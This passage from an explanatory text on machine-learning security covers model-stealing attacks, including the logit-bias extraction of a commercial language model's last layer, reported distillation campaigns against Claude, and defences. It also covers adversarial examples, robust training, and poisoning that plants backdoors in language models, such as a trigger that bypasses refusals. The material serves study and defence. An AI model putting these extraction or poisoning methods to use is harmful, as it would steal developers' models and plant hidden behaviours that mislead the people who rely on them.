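| (0, 1) | 0.0474 | −3 | w₂ + b = −3 |

The bias is −1 and the weights are 2 and −2. The copier can check these values by sending (1, 1) as a fourth query, which should again return 0.2689. After that, he can calculate the model's answers himself without paying for more queries.

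Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, point out that a model with d inputs needs only d + 1 such queries, provided no equation follows from the others. Across their test datasets, copying a model took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies gave the same label as the originals on every input tested. At the lowest price Google then allowed, 50 cents per thousand queries, each copy would have cost less than ten cents. The number of queries doesn't depend on how much the owner spent on training, so the clinic would still need d + 1 answers if the hospital had used a million records instead of a thousand.

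The researchers also copied models hosted by Amazon and by BigML, another company that trained and hosted models for customers. They had trained these models in their own accounts. Copying a classifier of handwritten digits on Amazon's service took 650 queries and 70 seconds.

A decision tree sorts inputs by a series of yes-or-no tests, so it has no smooth formula to invert. But it returns the same confidence value for every input that ends up on the same branch, so the value roughly identifies the branch. The copier changes one input at a time and notes where the value changes to learn what the tree tests for. Copying a tree trained on credit records took 1,150 queries.

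Neural networks are harder to copy. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked a small one with 2,225 unknown parameters, they could not solve the equations directly, so they used gradient descent to fit a copy to the network's answers. The copy agreed with the original on 98.7 per cent of test inputs with one query per unknown parameter, and on 99.96 per cent with five. This method can still produce the wrong parameters, and it becomes less dependable as networks grow.

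### Finding the kinks in a network

Many neural networks consist of ReLU units. Each unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The network as a whole is therefore a piecewise linear function, whose slope changes wherever a unit switches on or off. A copier who can see the network's numerical output can find where the slope changes and use those points to reconstruct the units.

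Take a network with a single hidden unit,

f(x₁, x₂) = 1 + 3 · max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 1)

The copier holds x₂ at 0 and raises x₁. The output stays at 1 until x₁ reaches 0.5 and then climbs. Before this kink, the output's slope is 0 in both inputs. Just past it, he measures a slope of 6 in x₁ and −3 in x₂. The change in slope, (6, −3), is 3 times the unit's weights, (2, −1). At the kink, 6 × 0.5 + b must be 0, so the bias b is −3. His copy is 1 + max(0, 6x₁ − 3x₂ − 3), which is the same function with the factor of 3 moved inside the max.

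In a network with many units, the user searches along a line. If the slopes at the two ends differ, there is a kink between them, and he can find it by repeatedly halving the interval. The kink alone doesn't show whether a unit switches on or off there. Because max(0, z) = z + max(0, −z), both cases can produce the same change in slope, and they differ only by a straight-line term, which other units might account for. Working out which case is correct is called sign recovery. Once he has the first layer, including the signs, he can calculate its output and attack the second layer in the same way.

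Jagielski and Papernot credit the basic method to Milli and colleagues, whose version needed exact arithmetic. Their own team got it to work on two-layer networks despite the rounding errors of 64-bit numbers. In 2020 Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov published an attack on deeper networks at a cryptography conference, and cryptographers have led the work since. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) says the problem attracts them because a ReLU network resembles a block cipher, the standard tool for encrypting data. Both alternate linear steps with small non-linear ones, and recovering the network's parameters is like recovering the cipher's secret key.

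### Copying from labels alone

An owner might respond by returning only the diagnosis, with no probability, but the copier can still work out every label of the two-input model. The label switches from "no" to "yes" where the log-odds pass zero. The copier knows that (0, 0) gives "no" and (1, 0) gives "yes", and by halving the gap ten times he locates the switch at x₁ = 0.5 to within a thousandth. A second search, between (0, 0) and (0, −1), finds a switch at x₂ = −0.5. The line through these two points, 2x₁ − 2x₂ − 1 = 0, separates the inputs labelled "no" from those labelled "yes".

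This took him about twenty queries instead of three, and he still doesn't know the probabilities, because a model with weights 4 and −4 and bias −2 has the same dividing line but is more confident on both sides of it. For larger models, Tramèr and colleagues found that attacks using labels alone produced copies that matched the original on over 99 per cent of the input space, but needed up to 100 times as many queries as attacks that used probabilities.

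For deep ReLU networks the labels-only attack uses the boundary between two labels, say "dog" and "cat". The boundary is flat within each piece of the patchwork and bends where it crosses a crease. A team that included Carlini and the cryptographer Adi Shamir described the following procedure in 2025:

1. Collect many bends in the boundary, and measure which way the boundary faces on either side of each.
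2. Group the bends that belong to the same unit.
3. From each group, calculate that unit's weights and bias, up to a common sign.
4. Recover the sign, then go on to the next layer.

An attack from the year before needed exponentially many steps to find the signs. The 2025 method was polynomial, so its work grows much more slowly with the size of the network, but its sign step was awkward. For each unit, the method had to walk along the boundary starting from 100 to 1,000 bends. The team had also tested this step on trained networks only by looking at their internal states, which a real copier can't see.

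*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) replaced the walk with a calculation on bends the copier already has. The calculation compares the unit's candidate weights with the direction of the boundary on each side of the bend. The match varies more from bend to bend on the side where the unit is on. With 50 bends per unit, this gave the right sign for 506 of 510 units in a network with five hidden layers of 128 units.

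They then ran the whole attack, from labels to finished copy, on trained networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 units. As far as they know, nobody had done this before for trained deep networks. The copies gave the same label as the originals on more than 98 per cent of 100,000 random inputs. This is good evidence that the copies are faithful in general. But the random inputs look like static, and the networks had learned to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing, so agreement on real pictures could be higher or lower.

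The attack also assumes that the copier knows the number of layers and units, can send any numbers as input, and faces a fully connected network computed with high precision. Cryptographers are now trying to remove these assumptions. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) addresses the need to know the layers and units. Others have attacked convolutional networks, the usual design for images, but *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) lists a common type, those with max pooling, as an open problem when the copier sees only labels. Sign recovery, at least, looks close to solved, since *Normal Alignment* (2026) presents another polynomial-time method for it.

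### One layer of a commercial language model

These attacks don't work on large language models. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) lists the obstacles. Language models take words as input, so an attacker can't make a tiny change to an input and measure how the output changes. They also use other kinds of unit, contain components that the attacks can't handle, return answers with limited precision, and are far larger than any network copied so far. The researchers therefore started with the last layer instead of the first.

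Before a language model chooses a token, it condenses the prompt into a list of h numbers, the hidden state. The length h is the model's hidden width. The last layer is a matrix W that turns these numbers into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary:

logits = W · hidden state

A vocabulary might have 100,000 tokens, while h is a few thousand. So each list of scores is very long, but every list is a weighted sum of the same h columns of W.

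A toy model with a hidden width of 2 and a vocabulary of five tokens shows why that reveals the width. Its matrix W has columns (1, 0, 2, 1, 3) and (0, 1, 1, −1, 2). A prompt with hidden state (1, 1) gets the scores (1, 1, 3, 0, 5), and one with hidden state (2, −1) gets (2, −1, 3, 3, 4). A third, with hidden state (3, 0), gets (3, 0, 6, 3, 9), which is the sum of the other two lists. The copier will never find more than two linearly independent lists, however many prompts he sends, so he learns that the width is 2.

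In a real model, rounding prevents any list from being an exact mixture of the others, so the copier uses singular value decomposition to measure how much each extra direction contributes and looks for a sudden drop. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047 after slightly more than 2,048 prompts. For five of the six open models tried, the method was off by at most one, apart from small variations between runs. For GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768 because that model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

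The same calculation also recovers W, up to a change of coordinates. For any invertible h-by-h matrix G, replacing W with W · G and multiplying the hidden states by the inverse of G produces the same scores, so the copier can't tell from the scores alone which version the model uses.

Commercial interfaces did not show customers all the scores. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for a few of the likeliest tokens, and it let customers add a bias to the score of any token they chose. That was enough. If an interface shows the top five, the copier adds a large bias B to four tokens, which pushes them into the top five beside the model's own favourite, r. For each boosted token i,

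log pᵢ − log pᵣ = (zᵢ + B) − zᵣ

where z stands for the original scores. He subtracts B, notes the difference, and moves on to the next four tokens.

Carlini and colleagues extracted the entire last layer of OpenAI's ada and babbage models for less than $20 and confirmed that their widths were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo for under $200, and estimated that extracting its full last layer would cost less than $2,000 in queries. OpenAI approved the extraction beforehand, and the researchers deleted the data afterwards. The width is useful to a competitor mainly as a clue to the model's total size, and the last layer alone is not enough to run a chatbot.

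OpenAI and Google responded by changing their interfaces to make the attack harder or more expensive. Withholding probabilities alone would not have been enough, because the researchers also found an attack on interfaces that return no probabilities but still accept a bias. As of September 2026, the published attacks that recover a whole network still target small networks like those of Ito and colleagues.

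### Distillation

A competitor can copy what a language model can do without obtaining its other layers. It can collect prompts in the area it cares about, such as programming, save the model's answers, and train its own model to give those answers a high probability. The loss is the same as in ordinary training, but the labels come from the model being copied. The model that supplies the answers is called the teacher, and the one trained on them is called the student.

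Jagielski and Papernot describe the same approach for classifiers. The thief has plenty of unlabelled inputs and saves the cost of labelling them by using the outputs of the victim's model as labels. He can make fewer queries by submitting only the inputs on which his own model is unsure, or by using methods that also learn from unlabelled data, so that he has to query only a small fraction of his inputs.

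This approach won't produce an exact copy. To see how close it could get, the researchers imagined a thief who knew everything about the victim's training, including the data. They ran the same training procedure twice. Random starting values, the random order of the data and even small inconsistencies in the graphics chips were enough to produce two different models. These differences hardly matter to a company that wants a model good at programming. *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) combines the two approaches for someone who wants the parameters themselves.

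Distillation is the main threat in practice because it needs only the plain text that every customer receives, not output probabilities or knowledge of the architecture. A larger teacher is no harder to learn from. The teacher can also grade the student's attempts, and the student's developer can use those grades as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores instead of examples.

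AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. Distillation, like other copying, breaches model secrecy only if done without the owner's permission.

### The campaigns reported in 2026

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, does not offer Claude in China. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude anyway. According to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with the model. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The requests focused on programming, the use of software tools and multi-step reasoning. In some of its requests, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria.

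Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic's post alleges breaches of its terms of service and regional restrictions, whereas Fortune (2026) reported a broader accusation of violating corporate law. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story.

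The numbers in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, are much larger. Anthropic attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese companies and gave totals for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | about 250,000 |
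| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | about 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | about 20,000 |

The other two were SenseTime and MiniMax. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude. Anthropic says MiniMax set up a reselling service through a shell company, apparently to collect such records itself. The total for the five is about twelve times the February figure. Better detection may explain some of the increase, and the two figures cover periods too different to compare properly.

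Some exchanges served purposes other than producing training examples. Zhipu also used Claude to score and clean its data, and Alibaba used it to help build software for training models. Anthropic reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. Some of these requests contained passwords and other confidential material, according to Anthropic. The copying of Claude therefore also breached the query privacy of Moonshot's and DeepSeek's customers.

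All these figures come from Anthropic. It can see the requests that reach its servers and try to trace them, and it says it identified the senders with high confidence. It can see much less of what happened to the answers afterwards, so its claim that Alibaba distilled Claude into three versions of its Qwen model is harder for outsiders to assess than the traffic count. Anthropic also sells a competing product and has long supported limits on exports of advanced chips to China, and in its February post it used the campaigns to argue for those limits. None of this makes the charges false, but outside confirmation would be useful.

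In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024 (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). The agencies believe that the Chinese government probably knew about the extraction, and they call distillation the core of these companies' strategy. Five of the six companies also appear in Anthropic's disclosures. China has rejected the accusations.

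The advisory deserves weight as an official finding that covers several American developers, but it contains at least one error. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The advisory says R1 came out in early 2025, and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but that wouldn't fit the dates they give either. Their general charge doesn't depend on this list, but their claims about which model learned from which need independent support.

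In October Anthropic announced that it had largely stopped distillers from extracting Claude's reasoning, the text that the model writes before it answers. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reported that the company put the reduction in harvested data at about 90 to 99 per cent, measured in reasoning tokens. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* notes that no independent auditor has checked this, and that distillers may still be trying or may have moved to other providers. Anthropic admits that it doesn't know how long the defences will hold, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*.

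If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges fell by 90 per cent, 15 million would remain, about the combined total of the three campaigns that alarmed Anthropic in February. A fall of 99 per cent would leave 1.5 million. Anthropic has written that distillation brought significant gains in its own research with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It didn't publish how many fewer, so it is hard to tell whether the reduction is large enough to spoil the copies.

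### What slows copying

**Coarser outputs.** The simplest defence is to return less information. If the owner of the two-input model rounds its probabilities to two decimal places, the copier sees 0.27, 0.73 and 0.05, and calculates a bias of −0.99 and weights of 1.99 and −1.95, which are nearly right. Rounding to one decimal place is a stronger defence, because the last probability becomes 0.0, which has no finite log-odds. But the copier can search for an input at which the rounded answer changes from 0.2 to 0.3. The true probability there is 0.25, which gives him an exact equation again, though the search takes extra queries.

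Coarser answers therefore mostly increase the number of queries a copier needs. Attacks that use only labels confirm this for larger models, at least in the laboratory. Coarser answers also withhold information that honest customers may need. A doctor would treat a 51 per cent chance of cancer differently from a 99 per cent chance, but a bare label doesn't distinguish them. For language models, the coarsest useful output is the text itself, which is what distillation uses. Some developers also hide a model's reasoning or alter its answers to suspected copiers.

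**Query limits.** A limit works if copying takes many more queries than honest use does. A logistic regression with d input features can be copied with only d + 1 queries. Any customer who wants more predictions than that would save money by copying the model first, and a limit low enough to prevent this would make the service useless. Distillation takes millions of exchanges, but the campaigns weaken limits by spreading these over many accounts. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February averaged fewer than 700 per account. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 860 from each, which is as many as a busy team of programmers could send.

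To detect copying, a model's owner has to look at accounts together. Anthropic explains that a prompt asking for careful data analysis is unremarkable until variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The company trains classifiers to spot such patterns and shares its findings with other developers and cloud providers. The NSA, CISA and the FBI also recommend such sharing, because each provider may see only part of a campaign. They also suggest comparing each account's usage with what would be expected for its subscription.

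Detection is better suited to distillation than to the algebraic attacks, because 41 queries to a small model may not look unusual. It can also block honest requests. The false-positive rate for Anthropic's newest filter is below 0.1 per cent, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. If that rate applies to single requests, up to a thousand in every million honest requests could be wrongly blocked. Since 24 September Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests to make repeated attempts expensive, and Clubic points out that innocent customers can be charged too.

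**Account checks.** An owner can verify who its customers are, ban those who copy, and restrict what new accounts may do. Anthropic now requires some users to prove their identity and has banned tens of thousands of accounts. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, developers with new accounts must send back the earlier parts of a conversation unchanged for several recent Claude models to keep using their previous reasoning. On two models, the rule applies to every account. Developers whose software shortens or edits long conversations for legitimate reasons may need to rewrite it.

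Banning accounts doesn't necessarily end a copying campaign. When Anthropic closed one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts it had linked to Alibaba, the traffic soon resumed from another pool. SenseTime's purchases are harder to stop, because someone who buys other people's conversations doesn't need an account. Bans also can't recover the answers a copier has already saved.

All four defences are limited because a correct answer that is useful to an honest customer is also a correctly labelled training example for a copier. Jagielski and Papernot conclude that copying for accuracy or fidelity may be impossible to prevent for some models if the copier can send enough queries and the owner keeps answering accurately. Exact recovery is a partial exception, since they proved it hard for worst-case networks. But trained networks are not the worst case, and the cryptographers have succeeded only on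 networks that turned out to be easier.

Defences that only delay copying can still be worth the expense. A developer earns most from a model while it is better than its competitors' models, and MiniMax's switch to the newest Claude within a day of its release suggests that copiers prefer a recent teacher model to an old one. If defences add six months or a few million dollars, some copiers will find it cheaper to train on their own data or buy a licence. If others copy the model anyway, its owner may still be able to prove where the copy came from, for instance with a watermark.

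## What makes a model's behaviour predictable to people, and what breaks it?

The hospital's model can surprise a clinic by misdiagnosing a case that any doctor would get right. It can also have strengths and weaknesses that nobody would guess from its earlier answers, so the clinic doesn't know which diagnoses to double-check.

A model that makes fewer errors can still be less safe to use. If the hospital's model always does badly on children's records, staff can find this out and send children to a specialist. A model that makes half as many errors may do more harm if its errors occur where nobody expects them, because staff will act on the wrong diagnoses.

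### Can people tell what a language model will get right?

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) describes two models that can answer any arithmetic question. One can do nothing else, while the other can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. A user who sees the second model solve a multivariable calculus problem may trust it with all three subjects. If she asks it 100 questions in each, it gets 200 right and 100 wrong. She uses the weaker model only for arithmetic, and it gets all 100 of those questions right. The stronger model gives her 100 more right answers and 100 more wrong ones, so she is worse off with it if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

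The researchers collected 18,972 judgements from online participants to find out how people form such expectations. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles. Participants did not know which model they were judging.

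Most randomly chosen pairs of questions did not change anyone's estimate, so later rounds used more pairs that were likely to. The changes were regular enough for BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would cause them, with an AUC of 0.81 (0.5 is chance). Wrong answers affected people's estimates more than right ones. On random pairs, BERT's predicted chance of a change averaged 46 per cent after a wrong answer and 32 per cent after a right one.

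Vafa and colleagues then used BERT's estimates of people's beliefs to score eight language models. Let b be a person's belief that the model will answer a question correctly, and let y be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The score for that question is

y · b + α · (1 − y) · (1 − b)

The researchers averaged this over many questions and rescaled it to run from 0 to 1. Confidence in a right answer raises the score, and so does doubt about a wrong one. The weight α is higher when wrong answers are more costly. It corresponds to a cautious user who relies on the model only if her belief is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50 per cent for an α of 1 and 99 per cent for an α of 99. Four of the eight models scored as follows:

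| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 turbo | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the best score of all eight models at the 50 per cent threshold and the worst at 99 per cent. Vafa and colleagues think this suggests that larger models can cause false confidence. The evidence is thin, because the scores at 99 per cent all lie between 0.379 and 0.392 and come from only 500 sampled pairs of questions. Wrong answers carry almost all the weight at that threshold, so scores near 0.38 mean that people would have given every model, large or small, roughly a 60 per cent chance of answering correctly on the questions it got wrong. A safer conclusion is that seeing one earlier answer did little to help people anticipate a model's mistakes, and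 that GPT-4's greater ability didn't help.

Some of the mistakes would have surprised almost anyone. In a puzzle about a football team, Llama-2 70B kept track of which player was in which position, but it then failed a nearly identical puzzle. People who saw the first answer became more confident that the model would solve the second puzzle.

People who use the same model every day see many of its answers and may learn its habits. Models and people's experience of them have also changed since 2024. Still, there is reason to expect that people will continue to find models hard to predict. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025), which tested models and not people's expectations of them, found that a model's success varied widely even between tasks on the same dataset, and that broad subject expertise did not explain the variation. A clinic that has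 checked a language model's predictions of diabetes therefore can't assume that it will predict heart disease equally well from the same records. The paper also found that asking a model to rate its own skill at a task was a comparatively unreliable guide to its success.

Papernot describes a method that helps users judge individual answers. It finds the training examples most similar to a new input by comparing the network's internal representations of them. A doctor using a diagnostic model could check whether these past cases resemble the patient. If the examples' labels disagree, the system can treat its answer as uncertain and decline to give it. This should catch many mistakes on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can look for inputs on which the model is both wrong and confident.

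### Small changes that add up

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong, though a person would not. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed how this can happen even in a very simple model.

Take logistic regression again, where the score (the log-odds) is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. An attacker may change each input by at most a small amount, ε. To lower the score, he reduces every input that has a positive weight by ε and raises every input that has a negative weight by ε. The score falls by

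ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

With 1,000 weights of size 0.1 and an ε of 0.01, the score shifts by 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 1. If it falls from 0.4 to −0.6, the patient's predicted chance of having the disease falls from 60 to 35 per cent. With 100,000 such inputs, the shift would be 100, even though no input changed by more than 0.01.

If the attacker had instead raised or lowered each of the 1,000 inputs by 0.01 at random, most of the effects would have cancelled out, and the score would typically have moved by about 0.03. A model can therefore work well with a noisy scanner and still fail against an attacker whose changes are no larger than the noise.

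Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6 per cent of test images. They then changed every pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white, choosing the direction based on that pixel's weight in the model, and the error rate rose to 99 per cent. The change is visible, but people can still read the digits.

For a neural network, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input in place of the weights:

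altered x = x + ε · sign(gradient)

A network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4 per cent of images altered in this way, and its average confidence in the wrong answers was 97.6 per cent. A rule to withhold low-confidence answers would have stopped few of these errors.

The researchers argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly around each input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by following a network's output from an image towards its altered version. The two images lay on different linear pieces, and the output changed slope significantly more often in that direction than in a random one. So the sum above shows how many tiny changes can add up to a large effect, but it doesn't fully explain why deep networks are vulnerable.

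### Patterns that people can't see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute adversarial examples to patterns in the data. Training rewards a classifier for using any pattern that predicts the label, even one people can't see. Some of these patterns are so faint that a tiny change to the input can reverse them.

In their terms, a feature f turns an input into a number. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive, so it tends to point to the right class. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every input. If the average is 0.5 and the attacker can lower it by 0.8, it falls to −0.3, and the feature then tends to point to the wrong class.

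They tested the idea by training a classifier on images that appeared to have the wrong labels:

1. They took the CIFAR-10 training photographs and picked a new class for each one at random.
2. They altered each photograph slightly, until an ordinary classifier assigned it to the new class.
3. They gave it the label of that class, so a picture that any person would call a dog might have the label "cat".
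4. They trained a new classifier on these pictures alone, and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

The new classifier got 63.3 per cent of the test photographs right, compared with 95.3 per cent for ordinary training and 10 per cent for guessing. The visible content of the training pictures had almost no connection with the labels, so the classifier must have learned mainly from patterns people can't see.

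A second version of the experiment addresses the possibility that the alterations might have added faint traces of real cats to the pictures labelled "cat". It chooses the new labels by a fixed rule, so that, for example, every dog is labelled a cat and every cat a deer. What people can see in the pictures now consistently predicts the wrong label, so a classifier that relied on it would do worse than guessing on real photographs. The new classifier still labelled 43.7 per cent of them correctly.

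This also explains why an alteration that fools one model often fools another, because models trained separately on similar data tend to learn the same faint patterns. It suggests that people can't foresee these errors by studying the pictures more closely, because the classifier is using information that is in the pictures but that people don't see.

Ilyas and colleagues accepted that adversarial examples might have other causes too. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how often this happens. They trained four more copies of the network under attack, each from different random starting values. If an alteration to an image also changes the copies' answers, it probably exploits a pattern in the data. If it affects only the original network, they call it an adversarial bug, meaning that it exploits a quirk of that network's parameters.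 Bugs made up a sizeable share of the successful attacks when the alterations were very small, while larger alterations mostly exploited patterns in the data. Bugs are also fragile. After random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes, 86 per cent of a set of images built to fool only one network went back to their original class, compared with under 5 per cent of ordinary adversarial images.

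Another of the 2019 results looks weaker after this work. Ilyas and colleagues had reported that ordinary training produced a fairly robust classifier when the training set was modified to keep mainly robust features. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, the classifier's accuracy under attack was 2.0 per cent, compared with 61.6 per cent for a network trained directly on adversarial examples. At least with this method, modifying the data is a poor substitute for adversarial training.

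### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the records as they are. Adversarial training minimises the average loss after an attacker has altered each of them as harmfully as the rules allow. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a minimum over a maximum:

choose θ to minimise the average of [ the maximum, over allowed δ, of ℓ(h(x + δ; θ), y) ]

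The attacker solves the inner problem by finding the alteration δ that most damages the current model, while the defender solves the outer one by finding parameters that keep this worst-case damage small. In the linear model with 1,000 weights, the worst alteration shifts the score by 1, so the right answer must lead by more than 1 to be safe. Training can reduce the necessary lead by shrinking the weights, and shrinking those that contribute little to the right answer does the least harm.

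For a neural network there is no exact formula for the worst alteration, so the training procedure searches for it:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the record.
2. Move every input value a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a value is now more than ε from where it started in the original record, move it back to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times, then update the parameters using the altered record with its correct label.

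Training with ten search steps takes roughly eleven times as much computation as usual. Mądry and colleagues also found that the network needs to be considerably larger than one that only classifies ordinary inputs.

The search could miss a worse alteration. To check, the team restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the losses it reached were all similar. This is good evidence that gradient-based methods won't find anything much worse, but it isn't proof.

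A defence can also appear to work only because it makes the model's gradients useless to the attacker. Papernot explains that the attacker can then find adversarial examples on a different model with informative gradients and use them against the defended one. Researchers now test defences with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, and RobustBench publishes the results on a leaderboard. For CIFAR-10, RobustBench usually limits attacks to changing each colour value by at most 8/255, about 3 per cent of the full range. *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 models there, published between 2018 and 2024.

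*Auto-ART* (2026) used ten of these models, and the strongest, from 2023, had a robust accuracy of 70.69 per cent. The leaderboard also includes models from 2024, so the record may be somewhat higher. Robustness has clearly improved since 2017, when Mądry and colleagues reached 46 per cent against their own attack, but even the 2023 model fails on almost three in ten small photographs after changes that would rarely mislead a person.

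Robust accuracy also measures resistance only to the kind of change tested. A model that resists small changes to every pixel may fail when an attacker makes large changes to a few. *Auto-ART* reports that testing several kinds of change exposes failures that testing only one kind misses. Adversarial training can lower accuracy on ordinary inputs, because it discourages using patterns that predict the label, and it can make membership inference easier.

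### A guarantee from added noise

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on which attack someone tries. The defender makes many copies of an input and adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each. The classifier labels every copy, and the system returns the most common label.

Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets that label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that no alteration shorter than a certain distance, the certified radius, can change the system's answer. In its simple form,

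certified radius = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share back into a point. If σ is 0.5 and 90 per cent of the copies get the same label, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or 0.64.

The formula comes from the arrangement of classes that makes the top label's share fall fastest, a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's path. If the attacker moves the input a distance r towards the boundary, the share falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which equals one half when r is the certified radius. This form assumes that all the remaining copies go to a single rival label. *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) explains that using the runner-up's actual share gives a somewhat better bound.

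Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values, so changing each by 8/255 gives a distance of about 1.74. A radius of 0.64 covers a change of just under 3/255 in every value, which is well short of the leaderboard's limit, although it also covers larger changes confined to a few values.

A defender could increase the radius by adding more noise, but the noise would also hide more of the picture from the classifier. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) raised the noise level σ from 0.12 to 3.00 on CIFAR-10. The average radius for correctly classified photographs rose from 0.34 to 1.80, but the classifier got fewer photographs right.

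The system also has to run the classifier many times for each answer. Because it estimates p from a sample, the guarantee holds only with high probability. A certificate only means that the answer won't change, so smoothing can certify a wrong diagnosis from the hospital's model.

### Poisoned training data

Someone who can alter the training data doesn't need to alter the inputs later. They could plant a backdoor by adding records to the hospital's data so that the finished model calls any scan with a certain mark healthy. The model behaves normally without the mark, so the hospital's usual accuracy tests won't reveal the backdoor, and a cryptographic backdoor may go undetected even when someone inspects the parameters directly.

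Language models are vulnerable to poisoning because developers train them on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiments below.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that a far smaller number was enough. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models were trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and the rest, all of the two smallest sizes, on about 10 or 40. At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They added 100, 250 or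 500 poisoned documents at random places in the data. Each document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish, to train the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

The measure of success was perplexity, which is high when each token is hard to predict from the text before it. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 documents, the increase was over 200 at the end of training in every model size, while 100 documents did not work. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens.

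The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless they included a trigger. Whether the trigger worked depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may be why adding clean data does so little to weaken the attack.

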